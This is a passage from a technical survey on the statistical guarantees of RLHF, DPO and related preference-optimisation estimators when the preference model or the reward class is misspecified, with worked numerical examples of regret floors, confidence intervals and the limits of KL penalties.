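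The assumption can fail even when both models are correct, because J leaves out the KL penalty. In the example with two responses, a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.5, the regularised optimum gives the better response 98.2% of the time. Overestimating the gap would raise both that share and J, so the true gap does not maximise J. If J includes the penalty, the true gap maximises it and the first-order term disappears.

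Ye and colleagues call the assumption restrictive, and their Theorem 3' drops it but adds a term, the gradient of J multiplied by the bias of θ̂. The bias is of order 1/n, so the added term vanishes as fast as the variance term and the floor is unchanged. However, θ̄ may no longer be a maximum of J, so the curvature can have either sign, and a noisier estimate can have lower expected regret. Theorem 3' therefore states only that a less variable estimator has a smaller bound on its regret.

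Taking the expectation also hides the main effect of the first-order term, which averages out almost completely over repeated datasets. In any one dataset, that term is of order 1/√n, much larger than the terms of order 1/n. The table applies the expansion to the two-response example, with and without annotators who press the wrong button 10% of the time. Regret is relative to the regularised optimum.

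| Comparisons | Average regret, no button errors | Average regret, 10% errors | Floor, 10% errors | Standard deviation between datasets, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0135 | 0.0130 | 0.0049 |
| 10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.0130 | 0.0130 | 0.0016 |
| 100,000 | 0.000002 | 0.0130 | 0.0130 | 0.0005 |

A hundredfold increase in data cuts the average regret by a factor of 100 if there are no button errors, but by about 4% if there are, because the floor makes up 96% of the regret at 1,000 comparisons. The variation between datasets is almost nine times the average excess over the floor. A developer whose sample overstates the gap by chance gets a policy with less regret than the floor, and collecting more data would probably make that policy worse.

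### Confidence intervals around the wrong value

A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated datasets. In the same example with 10% button errors, the fitted gap converges to 1.42 instead of 2. With 1,000 comparisons, a typical interval for the gap runs from 1.26 to 1.57. At those gaps, the policy chooses the better response 92.5% to 95.9% of the time, a range that excludes the true optimum of 98.2%.

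More data makes the interval for the gap less likely to contain the true value. With 100 comparisons, the interval contains it in about 40% of datasets. With 1,000, it does so in fewer than one in 100,000. With 10,000, the typical interval for the policy's share narrows to between 93.9% and 94.9%.

Statisticians have a standard correction for intervals from a wrong model, but it solves a different problem. In large samples, the variance of the estimate is approximately

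Var(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) A⁻¹ B A⁻¹

where A is the average curvature of the loss at θ̄ and B is the variance of the gradient that a single comparison contributes. If the model is correct, A equals B and the formula reduces to A⁻¹/n, which is what standard software reports. If the model is wrong, A and B can differ, so the reported variance can be too small or too large. Peter Huber derived the general form in 1967, and Halbert White developed it for misspecified likelihood models in 1982. It is called the robust or "sandwich" variance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹. Ye and colleagues arrive at the same expression in the proof of their Theorem 6.2.

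A 95% interval built with the robust variance contains θ̄ in about 95% of large datasets, but it is still centred on the same estimate. In the earlier example of three responses with true rewards of 4, 2 and 0 and 10% button errors, the fitted gap between the best and worst responses converges to 2.43, while the true gap is 4. With 1,000 comparisons, the ordinary interval runs from about 2.16 to 2.70 and the robust one from about 2.15 to 2.71, so both exclude the true gap. In the two-response example, the correction changes nothing because the fitted model matches the recorded win rate exactly and A equals B. Comparing A with B can therefore detect some misspecified models, but not this one.

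The correction matters more when comparisons depend on one another. Suppose 50 annotators each label 20 comparisons, and the gradients from any two comparisons by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what the formula for independent records gives, and the standard error is 2.2 times as large. A clustered version of the robust variance sums each annotator's gradients before computing B, which accounts for the correlation if there are enough annotators.

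Both formulas require A to be invertible, a condition that Ye and colleagues impose. A reward model with an adjustable constant in its last layer violates it, because the constant cancels in every comparison and so does not affect the loss. Holding the constant fixed solves this problem, but a large neural network has many other directions in parameter space along which the loss barely changes. An interval for reward differences or for the policy's behaviour avoids some of these problems, since different parameters can produce the same function.

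### Efficiency, pessimism and the choice of pairs

If the model is correct, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller variance than maximum likelihood in large samples, but this can fail if the model is wrong. Under a correct model, the gradient at θ̄ averages zero on every pair of responses. A wrong model predicts too high a win rate on some pairs and too low on others, so the gradients cancel only when averaged over all pairs. The choice of sampled pairs therefore adds noise to the estimate. In the length example with equal sampling, this noise accounts for 6% of the estimate's variance. Ye and colleagues show that an estimator that uses knowledge of π_ref can remove such noise while still converging to θ̄.

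Pessimistic methods rely on a confidence region, so errors in that region carry over to them. Suppose people follow the normal link and one response has a true lead of 1. A logistic fit to 1,000 comparisons gives a typical interval of 1.50 to 1.84, and a pessimistic method would treat 1.50 as the worst case. Button errors instead cause the fit to understate the lead, so the lower end of the interval happens to be a safe bound.

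Pessimism can also select the wrong response. In the length example with 100,000 comparisons, the interval for θ is roughly 0.085 to 0.103. The worst-case lead over the medium response is 0.085 for the long response and −0.103 for the short one, so the method chooses the long response, whose true reward is 0.8 below the medium one's. A developer who knew a limit on the misspecification error could widen the region by that amount and restore the guarantee. But the developer cannot learn the limit from the comparisons, and the added width would not shrink with more data.

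When the model is wrong, θ̄ depends partly on which pairs are compared, so the choice of pairs affects all of this. A developer can check for this dependence on existing data by reweighting the comparisons, fitting the model again and seeing whether the estimate moves by more than sampling error. In the length example, tripling the weight on comparisons of medium answers with long ones moves θ from 0.09 to −0.12. With 10,000 comparisons, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.015, so the shift is much larger than sampling error. The check cannot detect an error that leaves the fit perfect, such as a fixed bonus for longer answers.

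### How far the KL penalty limits the damage

In the length example, whether training helps depends on β. With equal reference probabilities, π_ref has an average true reward of 0.4. As β falls, the learned policy's average true reward first rises, peaking at 0.411 when β ≈ 0.28. It then declines, dropping below that of π_ref at β ≈ 0.14 and approaching 0.2 as β goes to zero.

For large β, the change in average true reward is approximately the covariance of the true and learned rewards under π_ref, divided by β. A small move away from π_ref therefore increases average true reward whenever the two rewards are positively correlated over typical responses. As the policy moves further, the result depends increasingly on the responses with the highest learned reward, where the correlation may not hold.

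Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error in the reward model on the data distribution guarantees a policy with low regret. However, for any fixed level of error, some data distributions allow a reward model with that error to lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy.

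An example shows why the penalty may not be enough. Suppose π_ref gives a harmful response, with a true reward of 0, once in 10,000 responses, and otherwise gives responses with a reward of 1. The learned reward is exact except that it scores the harmful response at 2.14. Its average absolute error under π_ref is only 0.0002 because the harmful response is rare. But at β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the odds of the harmful response by exp(1.14/0.1), or about 90,000, and gives it 90% of the time. The policy's average true reward falls from almost 1 to 0.1.

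At β = 1, the same learned reward would raise the harmful response's share only to 0.03%. For the share to reach 90% again, the response's learned reward would have to be 12.4, which would still make the average error only 0.0012. For this π_ref, an average error below 0.0001 would rule the problem out, because the harmful response could not have a higher learned reward than the others. The required accuracy depends on how rare the worst responses are, which a developer seldom knows.

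This kind of result describes the worst case among all reward models with a given error, but doesn't show that training would select the worst one. With unlimited data and correct models, the comparisons would eventually correct the harmful response's score. But only about two in 10,000 comparisons drawn from π_ref would include that response, so a reward model trained on a finite dataset could easily keep the error. If the reward class is too narrow to score the response correctly, the error can remain no matter how much data the developer collects.

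**Heavy-tailed error.** *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if, among responses from π_ref, the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. The paper shows that some policies can then reach an arbitrarily high learned reward despite the KL penalty, while earning no more true reward than π_ref.

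Suppose the learned reward's error on a response from π_ref exceeds t with probability 1/t². One response in a trillion has an error above one million. Consider a policy that follows π_ref 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives one of these rare responses. Its average learned reward is more than 1,000 higher than π_ref's, but its KL divergence from π_ref is only 0.02. Its average true reward can differ from π_ref's by at most 0.1% of the true reward's range. No fixed KL penalty coefficient β prevents this, because a policy can always use rarer responses with larger errors. By contrast, if the error were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 1,000 would require a KL divergence of 500,000.

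Kwa and colleagues also identify a case in which relaxing the penalty improves the policy. It requires light tails, and the argument is simplest when the error is also independent of the true reward under π_ref. The weight exp((true reward + error)/β) then splits into two factors, and the error factor has the same average at every level of true reward. The learned policy therefore achieves exactly the same average true reward as a policy trained with a perfect reward model at the same β, although it moves further from π_ref.

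Light-tailed error alone does not guarantee a good policy. In the length example, all the errors are bounded, but they depend on the response, so the policy can still end up giving only the long one. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured had tails consistent with light-tailed error. A language model with a maximum response length can produce only finitely many responses, so the errors on them are always bounded in the strict sense. In practice, it matters whether the errors keep growing over the range that training can reach.

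**Spurious features.** Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes misspecification with a weighted sum. Let q be the probability that a response is acceptable and s a feature that the preference data reward but that has no intrinsic connection to acceptability. The learned reward is αq + (1 − α)s, where α between 0 and 1 measures how well it is aligned. According to Proposition 6, the policy multiplies the reference probability of responses with acceptability q, before rescaling, by

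exp(αq/β) × m(q)

where m(q) is the average of exp((1 − α)s/β) over reference responses with that acceptability. If s is independent of q, then m is constant and cancels, and acceptability improves as it would under a perfect reward with a penalty of β/α. If acceptable responses tend to have less of the spurious feature, m(q) falls as q rises and works against the first factor.

Suppose 80% of reference responses are sound and have a 0.9 chance of being acceptable. The other 20% are flattering but flawed, have a 0.3 chance of being acceptable, and are the only ones with s = 1. On average, 78% of reference responses are acceptable.

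| Alignment α | Acceptable at β = 1 | Acceptable at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 51.1% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 89.1% |

When α = 0.5, the flawed responses have a higher learned reward than the sound ones, and a larger penalty prevents most of the harm. The ranking reverses at α = 0.625, and by α = 0.8 the same penalty prevents most of the gain. The best choice of β therefore depends on whether the learned reward favors the sound responses, which the developer cannot observe.

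Gans also covers the case α = 1, in which the learned reward equals acceptability. Theorem 4 shows that the policy then does at least as well as π_ref, at every β, on any objective that never decreases as acceptability rises. The same argument extends to a misspecified reward if exp(αq/β) × m(q) never decreases with q. Proposition 6 does not establish whether this condition holds. Gans argues that relying on it is less safe when the relation between s and q differs between the preference data and deployment, and recommends a larger penalty as a precaution.

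### The guarantees side by side

The middle column assumes an unrestricted reward class, and the last column assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each entry describes what holds in general, so stronger guarantees can hold in particular cases.

| Guarantee | Both models correct | Preference model wrong | Reward class wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence to the regularised optimum at fixed β | Yes | No; the policy converges to the optimum for the closest Bradley–Terry model | No; the policy converges to the optimum for the closest reward in the class |
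| Regret falling to zero | Yes, against the regularised optimum; against the outright maximiser only as β also goes to zero | Not at fixed β; as β goes to zero, yes if only the link is wrong and pairs are independent draws from π_ref; undefined if no true reward exists | No, unless the best response still ranks first and β goes to zero |
| Valid confidence intervals | Yes, under the usual regularity conditions | Only for θ̄, using the robust variance | Only for θ̄, using the robust variance |
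| Statistical efficiency | Yes, in large samples | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Pessimistic bounds | Yes, but useful only with enough coverage | No, unless widened by a known limit on the error | No, unless widened by a known limit on the error |
| Independence from how pairs were sampled | Yes, in the limit, if the pairs connect all the relevant responses | No | No |

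## Estimators that need fewer or different assumptions

Several estimators are meant for developers who doubt the Bradley–Terry model or their reward class. One has the same limit as ordinary training but less noise around it. Others estimate the link function, or replace the regularised optimum with a target that exists whatever people prefer. Each still needs its own assumptions, usually about π_ref or the policy class.

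### Less noise around the same limit

Ye and colleagues' variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO) adds a second model of people's choices to ordinary training. This auxiliary model, p_aux(x, y, y'), can be a larger reward model, or a model that scores pairs of responses directly and so can represent cyclic preferences. The developer fits it first, then holds it fixed.

Write ℓ_θ(x, y, y', z) for the logistic loss on one record, with z = 1 if y won and z = 0 if y' won. Let ℓ̄_θ be the average of this loss when the auxiliary model supplies the outcome:

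ℓ̄_θ(x, y, y') = p_aux(x, y, y') ℓ_θ(x, y, y', 1) + (1 − p_aux(x, y, y')) ℓ_θ(x, y, y', 0)

VRPO minimises the average over records of

ℓ_θ(x, y, y', z) − ℓ̄_θ(x, y, y') + E[ℓ̄_θ(x, ỹ, ỹ')]

where ỹ and ỹ' are fresh responses that π_ref gives to the same prompt. Nobody has to label them, because the auxiliary model predicts which one people would prefer.

If the developer knows π_ref, the recorded pairs and the fresh pairs have the same distribution. The two auxiliary terms then cancel on average, however inaccurate the auxiliary model is, and VRPO converges to the same θ̄ as ordinary training. The benefit of VRPO is a less noisy estimate of θ̄. In the length example, a sample may by chance contain too many comparisons of medium answers with long ones, which pull θ down. The auxiliary terms estimate the effect of this imbalance and subtract it.

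Now suppose the auxiliary model is exactly right but the developer has the wrong π_ref. The recorded loss and the term subtracted from it cancel on average, leaving the expected loss on pairs from the wrong policy, with the right win rates. A correctly specified main model fits every pair exactly, so a different mix of pairs does not move the minimum of the loss. By Theorem 6.1, the true parameter minimises VRPO's expected loss if the preference model and the reward class are both correct and either π_ref or the auxiliary model is correct. Statisticians call this double robustness.

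Double robustness fails when the main model is wrong, because θ̄ then depends on the mix of pairs. With equal sampling in the length example, θ̄ is about 0.094. If the developer wrongly believes that π_ref gives the short response 1/7 of the time and each of the others 3/7 of the time, VRPO converges to −0.12, the value for the assumed policy, even with a perfect auxiliary model. Ye and colleagues therefore call double robustness a by-product and variance reduction the main benefit.

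Theorem 6.2 describes the variance when π_ref is known. The variance of the ordinary estimator minus that of VRPO is

(1/n) A⁻¹ H A⁻¹ + a term of order n^(−3/2) + a term of order ‖p_aux − p*‖²/n

where A is the curvature of the loss at θ̄, H is a positive semi-definite matrix, and ‖p_aux − p*‖ is the auxiliary model's largest error on any pair. The part with H can never favour the ordinary estimator, but the other two terms can.

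With a single prompt, the noise that one comparison adds to the gradient comes from which pair the annotator saw and which response won. Apart from a factor for the features, the outcome contributes p*(1 − p*) to the variance, and the choice of pair contributes (p* − p_θ̄)². VRPO can remove only the contribution from the choice of pair. This is 6% of the variance in the length example, as given earlier, and 0.09/(0.16 + 0.09) = 36% in the cycle with 80% majorities, where the fitted probability is 50%. But if the three responses in the cycle are equally common, VRPO converges more precisely to a policy that is no better than π_ref.

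If the auxiliary model is imperfect, the choice of pair still contributes up to (p* − p_aux)². VRPO therefore helps if the auxiliary model is closer to the truth than the main model. If the main model is correct, H is zero and a flawed auxiliary model adds noise.

The fresh responses also add noise, because a developer can sample only a finite number of them. With K fresh pairs per record and an accurate auxiliary model, VRPO keeps a fraction 1 − 1/K of the variance reduction, so a single fixed pair per record does not reduce the variance at all. Ye and colleagues approximate the expectation by sampling one pair for each prompt. By this calculation, the approximation lowers the variance only if training draws a new pair each time it returns to the prompt. VRPO does not change the regret floor R(θ̄).

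### Total preference as the target

Lowering the floor takes a richer model or a different target. Doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), from Xu and colleagues, maximises total preference, which exists whether or not people's choices reflect a reward. Write it as

T(π) = E[p*(x, y, y')], with y from π and y' from π_ref

The developer has to estimate T for policies that did not produce the data. A direct estimate uses a fitted preference function p̂. The policy π generates a new response to each prompt, p̂ predicts how likely that response is to beat each of the two recorded ones, and the estimate is the average of these predictions. The estimate is consistent if p̂ converges to p*.

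An importance-weighted estimate needs no preference function. It gives each recorded response the weight w(y) = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), then averages half of the winning response's weight over all records. If π gives some response three times as often as π_ref does, each of its recorded wins counts three times. The average converges to T(π) if the developer has the right π_ref.

DRPO starts from the direct estimate and adds the average over records of

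½ [w(y) − w(y')] [z − p̂(x, y, y')]

The last bracket is the error of p̂ in predicting a recorded choice. If p̂ is right, these errors average zero on every pair, so the estimate is unbiased whatever the weights are. If p̂ is wrong but π_ref is right, the weighted errors cancel the bias of the direct estimate on average, so the sum is still unbiased.

When both are wrong, the bias is a product. Let e(y, y') be the error p̂ − p*, and suppose the wrong π_ref multiplies the weight of response y by 1 + δ(y). The direct estimate has bias E[e(y, y')], where y comes from π and y' from the true π_ref. The correction averages −E[(1 + δ(y)) e(y, y')], because e changes sign when the two responses swap places and the two halves of the correction therefore agree. The bias of the sum is

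−E[δ(y) e(y, y')]

For example, suppose π_ref gives responses A and B equally often and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. If a policy always gives A, its response is compared with A half the time and with B half the time, so its total preference is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65. Now suppose p̂ puts A's win rate over B at 60%, and the developer's estimate of π_ref gives A a weight of 2.4 instead of the correct 2.

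| Estimator | Limit | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Importance-weighted | 0.78 | +0.13 |
| Doubly robust | 0.67 | +0.02 |

The weight is off by 20% and the predicted preference by 0.1 on average, so the bias is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Halving both errors would cut the bias to a quarter.

If the errors in p̂ and π_ref both shrink faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than the sampling noise, which is of order n^(−1/2). Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate then attains the smallest mean squared error possible for well-behaved estimators in large samples. The proof assumes that the developer fits p̂ and π_ref on separate data, or splits the sample so that neither model is applied to records used to fit it.

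The theory also requires bounded weights, which are hard to guarantee for long texts. If π makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than π_ref does, the response's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Xu and colleagues cap the weights in practice. Reducing a weight from 10 to 5 has the same effect as an error of δ = −0.5, so the bias for that response is half the error in p̂. With capped weights, knowing π_ref no longer fully protects the estimate against a wrong preference function.

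### Regret bounds for PPO, DPO and DRPO

DRPO trains the policy to maximise the estimated total preference minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. Theorem 5 bounds how far its total preference falls short of the best in the policy class by a constant times

β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref × e_p

Here v measures the complexity of the policy class, e_ref is the root-mean-square relative error in π_ref, and e_p is the root-mean-square error in the preference function. The β comes from the penalty, which is at most β log C because the theorem assumes that no policy in the class multiplies a response's probability by more than some constant C. If β goes to zero as n grows, the shortfall disappears when either π_ref or p̂ is right, even if preferences contain cycles. The shortfall is measured against the best policy in the class, so a narrow class can still yield a poor policy.

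Theorem 7 compares the regret of three methods in true reward. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the policy class contains the policy with the highest true reward. Write e_r for the error in the estimated reward. Up to constants and a smaller term, v/n, the bounds are:

| Method | Penalty and sampling error | Error from the fitted models |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage RLHF with PPO | β + √(v/n) | e_r |
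| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β | e_ref |
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) | e_ref × e_r |

With e_ref = 0.2 and e_r = 0.1, the values in the last column are 0.1 for PPO, 0.2 for DPO and 0.02 for DRPO. These are upper bounds with unknown constants, so DRPO might not have the lowest regret on a given problem. Xu and colleagues claim only that its regret is likely to be smaller.

DRPO's advantage over DPO depends on π_ref being uncertain. If β shrinks like 1/log n (the paper's β here must be a misprint for 1/β), DPO's penalty term becomes negligible and its sampling error grows only by a factor of log n. The two bounds therefore differ only by that factor when developers know π_ref, as they do if they sampled the responses from their own model.

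DPO's bound also requires extra conditions, which must rule out some of the cases in the discussion of narrow policy classes. In the length example with two equally good responses, the class contains policies arbitrarily close to one that always gives the same one of the two, but DPO stays at π_ref for every β, even if the developer knows π_ref exactly.

### When total preference and true reward agree

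Theorem 7 can measure DRPO by true reward because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a higher reward also has a higher win rate against π_ref. Without the KL penalty, the policy that always gives the best response therefore maximises both average reward and total preference, provided the policy class contains it. Otherwise, the two can have different maximisers. Suppose π_ref almost always gives a response with a reward of 0, and the class contains only two policies. The steady one always earns a reward of 1, and the erratic one earns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise. The erratic policy has the higher average reward, at 4.5, but wins only 63% of comparisons with π_ref, while the steady one wins 73%. Total preference is therefore higher for the steady policy, because it counts every win equally, whatever the difference in reward.

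With the KL penalty, the two maximisers generally differ even if the class is unrestricted. Total preference is the average win rate of π's responses, so the closed form for the best policy applies with the win rate in place of the reward. For example, suppose two responses are equally likely under π_ref, their rewards differ by 2, and β = 0.5. Their win rates against π_ref are 69% and 31%. The policy that maximises penalised total preference gives the better response 68% of the time, whereas the regularised optimum gives it 98.2% of the time.

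A smaller β would close this gap, but no single β does so in general. For example, three equally common responses with rewards of 5, 4 and 0 have win rates of 74%, 58% and 17%. The differences between successive rewards are in the ratio 1 to 4, while those between successive win rates are in the ratio 1 to 2.6. A policy's log-odds between responses are proportional to these differences, so the two policies will not match, whatever β each one uses.

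Identity preference optimization (IPO), introduced by Azar and colleagues, has the same penalised target as DRPO. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one and, according to Xu and colleagues, lacks DRPO's protection against a wrong π_ref. Nash learning instead targets the maximal lottery. It needs a preference function that is accurate for pairs of responses from any policies compared during training, and most work on it focuses on computing the equilibrium rather than estimating preferences from limited data.

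### An unknown link function

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the true reward and leaves the link function unknown. People's choices follow

p*(x, y, y') = F(r*(x, y) − r*(x, y'))

for some increasing F that the developer does not have to specify. The method is semiparametric because it combines a policy with parameters θ and a link that can be any increasing curve.

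If F is unknown, so is the unit of reward. Doubling every reward and stretching F to match leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, but it changes the regularised optimum at a fixed β. In the example with two responses and β = 0.5, a gap of 2 leads to a policy that gives the better response 98.2% of the time, and a gap of 4 to one that gives it 99.97% of the time. No amount of comparison data could tell these apart. Kallus therefore fixes a budget κ in place of β, and the target is the policy with the highest true reward among those whose average KL divergence from π_ref is at most κ. As long as the budget binds, this target, π*, is the regularised optimum for some β*. Doubling the rewards doubles β* and leaves the policy alone. (Kallus also allows measures of distance other than the KL divergence.)

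As in DPO, the closed form for π* expresses differences in reward through the policy:

r*(x, y) − r*(x, y') = β* [log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − log(π*(y'|x)/π_ref(y'|x))]

For any policy π_θ in the class, let t_θ(x, y, y') be the same bracket with π_θ in place of π*. Kallus calls this number the index. If the class contains π*, some θ* gives t_θ* equal to the bracket above, and then

p*(x, y, y') = G(t_θ*(x, y, y')), where G(u) = F(β*u)

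The choice probability depends on the prompt and the two responses only through one number, and an unknown increasing curve G converts that number into the probability. Econometricians call this a single-index model and have studied it since the 1980s. DPO assumes that G is a logistic curve with a slope set by β.

### Fitting the curve

Kallus's simplest estimator removes the unknown curve by profiling, which means fitting the best curve for each θ before comparing values of θ. For a given θ, the developer sorts the records by their index and finds the non-decreasing curve that makes the recorded choices most probable. A standard algorithm finds this curve by averaging neighbouring outcomes wherever they are in the wrong order.

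For example, suppose five records are each labeled 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Sorting them by one policy's index gives the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with 0.5. The fitted curve is 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, and the recorded choices have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another policy sorts the same records into 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, the curve fits them perfectly and their probability is 1, so profiling gives that policy the higher score. With enough data relative to the complexity of the policy class, a good score reflects people's preferences rather than a lucky ordering.

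This score depends only on the order of the indices, so applying any increasing function to them leaves it unchanged. Multiplying all the indices by one positive constant leaves the policy unchanged, because the budget κ then resets the scale, but stretching them unevenly changes how far the policy moves on different prompts.

A third response helps here. Suppose each prompt has only two possible responses, the reward gap is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time. The better response wins 68.5% of the time on the first prompt and 88.6% on the second. A logistic fit estimates the gaps as 0.78 and 2.05, a ratio of 2.6 instead of 4. If the link is unknown, any ratio above 1 fits the data equally well.

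Suppose we add a prompt with five responses, each better than the next by 1. The better of two neighbouring responses wins 68.5% of comparisons, so the gap between them must equal the gap on the first prompt. The best response beats the worst 88.6% of the time, so their gap must equal the gap on the second prompt. We can now compare the two gaps without knowing the shape of the link. The best and worst responses are four steps apart, so the gap on the second prompt is four times the gap on the first.

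Kallus's Theorem 3 generalises this reasoning. If an increasing function m turns one set of indices into another that fits equally well, then m must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), because indices add up along a path from y to y' to y''. The only increasing functions that do this multiply by a constant. The theorem requires the data to cover triples of responses with gaps of nearly every size. Three responses to a single prompt are not enough. If their rewards are 5, 4 and 0, we can learn from the win rates only that the second gap is larger than the first.

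Theorem 4 shows that the profiled estimate converges to the target policy under these conditions and some technical ones, but it gives no rate. Kallus derives rates for two variants.

This variant replaces the best non-decreasing curve with a smooth one, fitted by an ordinary regression of outcomes on the index. Errors in the curve then affect the policy only through products of small errors, much as in DRPO. For a policy class of limited complexity, the policy's error is of order √(log n/n), which is the same as with a known link up to the logarithm. The regression does not force the curve to rise, so an index and its negative fit equally well, and choosing the wrong sign would lead to the policy with the lowest reward. The developer therefore has to check on separate data that a higher index goes with more wins.

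**Ranking pairs of pairs.** Instead of fitting a curve, the other variant pairs records that the first response won with records that it lost, and counts how often the won record has the higher index. Its guarantee can be much weaker for rich policy classes. At one level of complexity that Kallus works out, the error shrinks like n^(−1/4) with the smooth curve and n^(−1/12) with ranking, ignoring logarithms. If these rates are exact, halving the error takes 16 times as much data with the smooth curve and about 4,000 times as much with ranking.

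Counting is unsuitable for gradient-based training, so in practice Kallus replaces it with a logistic loss on the sum of two records' indices, each taken as winner minus loser. This brings back part of the original problem, because with no restriction on the index, the loss is lowest when the index equals the log-odds of p*. Those log-odds are differences in reward only if the link is logistic. For any other link, a policy class that contains π* may not contain the minimiser, and the convergence theorem does not apply.

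After training, the developer has to rescale the policy to meet the budget. With the KL divergence, the rescaled policy is proportional to π_ref^(1−1/β) × π_θ^(1/β). A one-dimensional search on m prompts finds the right β with an error of about 1/√m. A language model cannot sample exactly from this mixture one token at a time, so Kallus instead mixes the two models' scores for each next token, which works well if the trained policy stays close to π_ref.

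Semiparametric preference optimization still assumes that a true reward exists, which rules out cyclic preferences. It also assumes the same link for every prompt and every pair. The attention model described earlier violates this assumption because its link is steep for obvious differences and flat for subtle ones. Manski's maximum score, an older estimator that Kallus discusses, lets the link vary between pairs and requires only that the majority prefers the better response. But then the data identify only which response in each pair is better. The sizes of the reward gaps, and therefore the target policy, generally cannot be recovered unless the index is as simple as a linear function. Finally, the policy class must contain π*, and a class that is too narrow causes the same problem here as for DPO.

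### Imitating the preferred responses

Direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), from Higuchi and Suzuki, assumes neither a reward function nor a link function. It uses single responses that annotators marked as preferred or not preferred, with distributions p⁺(y|x) and p⁻(y|x) respectively, and trains the policy to match p⁺. A comparison supplies one response of each kind.

It is possible to say exactly what p⁺ is when the data come from comparisons. Let W(x, y) be the win rate of response y against π_ref. If both responses in a pair are independent draws from π_ref, y can be the winner as either the first or the second response, so

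p⁺(y|x) = 2 π_ref(y|x) W(x, y) and p⁻(y|x) = 2 π_ref(y|x) (1 − W(x, y))

So DDRO's target is the distribution we get by drawing two responses from π_ref and letting a person pick one. Since W is at most 1, no response can become more than twice as likely as it is under π_ref. In the example with a reward gap of 2, the better response has W = 69%, so the target assigns it a probability of 69%. The earlier figure of 88.1% applies if annotators never see two copies of the same response.

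The total preference of p⁺ equals 1/2 plus twice the variance of W under π_ref. It is therefore at least 1/2, whatever people prefer, but never more than 2/3.

For such pairs, both p⁺ and the unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit depend on people's preferences only through W. In the symmetric cycle that Higuchi and Suzuki cite as a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, p⁺ therefore equals π_ref, and DDRO converges to the same policy as DPO. DDRO is consistent for its target in that case because the target does not reflect the cycle.

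To estimate p⁺, DDRO assumes that the reference policy is a mixture with the same proportions on every prompt:

π_ref = t p⁺ + (1 − t) p⁻

For independent pairs from π_ref, adding the two formulas above shows that this holds exactly with t = 1/2. Dividing by p⁺ and rearranging expresses the ratio p⁻/p⁺ in terms of π_ref/p⁺. Replacing p⁺ with the policy gives the model's version of the ratio:

g_θ = [π_ref/π_θ − t] / (1 − t)

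DDRO then minimises

E over p⁺ of log(1 + g_θ) + E over p⁻ of log(1 + 1/g_θ)

This is the loss of a classifier that assigns probability 1/(1 + g_θ) to a response being a preferred one. The loss is lowest when g_θ equals the true ratio p⁻/p⁺, which happens when π_θ = p⁺. The argument does not use a model of how people choose.

### Keeping the ratio bounded

The true ratio p⁻/p⁺ equals (1 − W)/W for independent pairs. It is 1 for a response that wins half the time, 999 for one that wins once in a thousand, and infinite for one that always loses. Higuchi and Suzuki found that the gradient spiked during training, and they stabilised it by passing each loss term through a function that flattens large values. Takahashi and colleagues point out that this changes what training minimises, so the proof of consistency no longer covers the version of DDRO that people use. Higuchi and Suzuki's theorem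 also leaves out the KL penalty used in their practical method.

Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), by Takahashi and colleagues, has the same target and the same mixture assumption, with α in place of t. It models the ratio of p⁺ to the mixture instead:

p⁺/π_ref = p⁺ / (α p⁺ + (1 − α) p⁻)

This ratio can never exceed 1/α, because the denominator is at least α p⁺. For independent pairs it is simply 2W, which lies between 0 and 2. With T = log(π_θ/π_ref) and s(T) = log(1 + exp(T)), the loss is

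(1 + α) s(T) − T for a preferred response and (1 − α) s(T) for one that is not preferred

We can check that the loss has the right minimum by setting α = 1/2 and weighting the two parts by how often response y appears as a winner and as a loser. The derivative is zero when σ(T) = 2W/(1 + 2W), or equivalently when exp(T) = 2W. The policy is then 2 π_ref W = p⁺.

The bounded ratio also limits the influence of each example. In the gradient, a preferred response has a coefficient between −1 and α, and any other response has one between 0 and 1 − α. The gradient stops increasing the probability of a preferred response once the policy produces it 1/α times as often as π_ref does. Clipping the total gradient would not have the same effect, because a few extreme examples could already have determined its direction.

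Both papers bound the average squared difference between the policy's probabilities and those of p⁺, with sampling error of order 1/√N + 1/√M for N preferred and M other responses. DDRO's bound contains the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest positive probability that p⁺ gives any response. For a paragraph of text, m is so small that the bound is useless. RDRO's bound replaces this factor with one that depends on α, but for the logistic loss its other constants are still finite only if π_θ/π_ref is bounded away from zero and infinity.

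Neither bound is very informative about long responses at realistic sample sizes. If π_θ and p⁺ both give every response a probability below one in a million, their average squared difference is below 10⁻¹², even if the policy is untrained. The theorems do establish convergence in the limit if the policy class contains p⁺.

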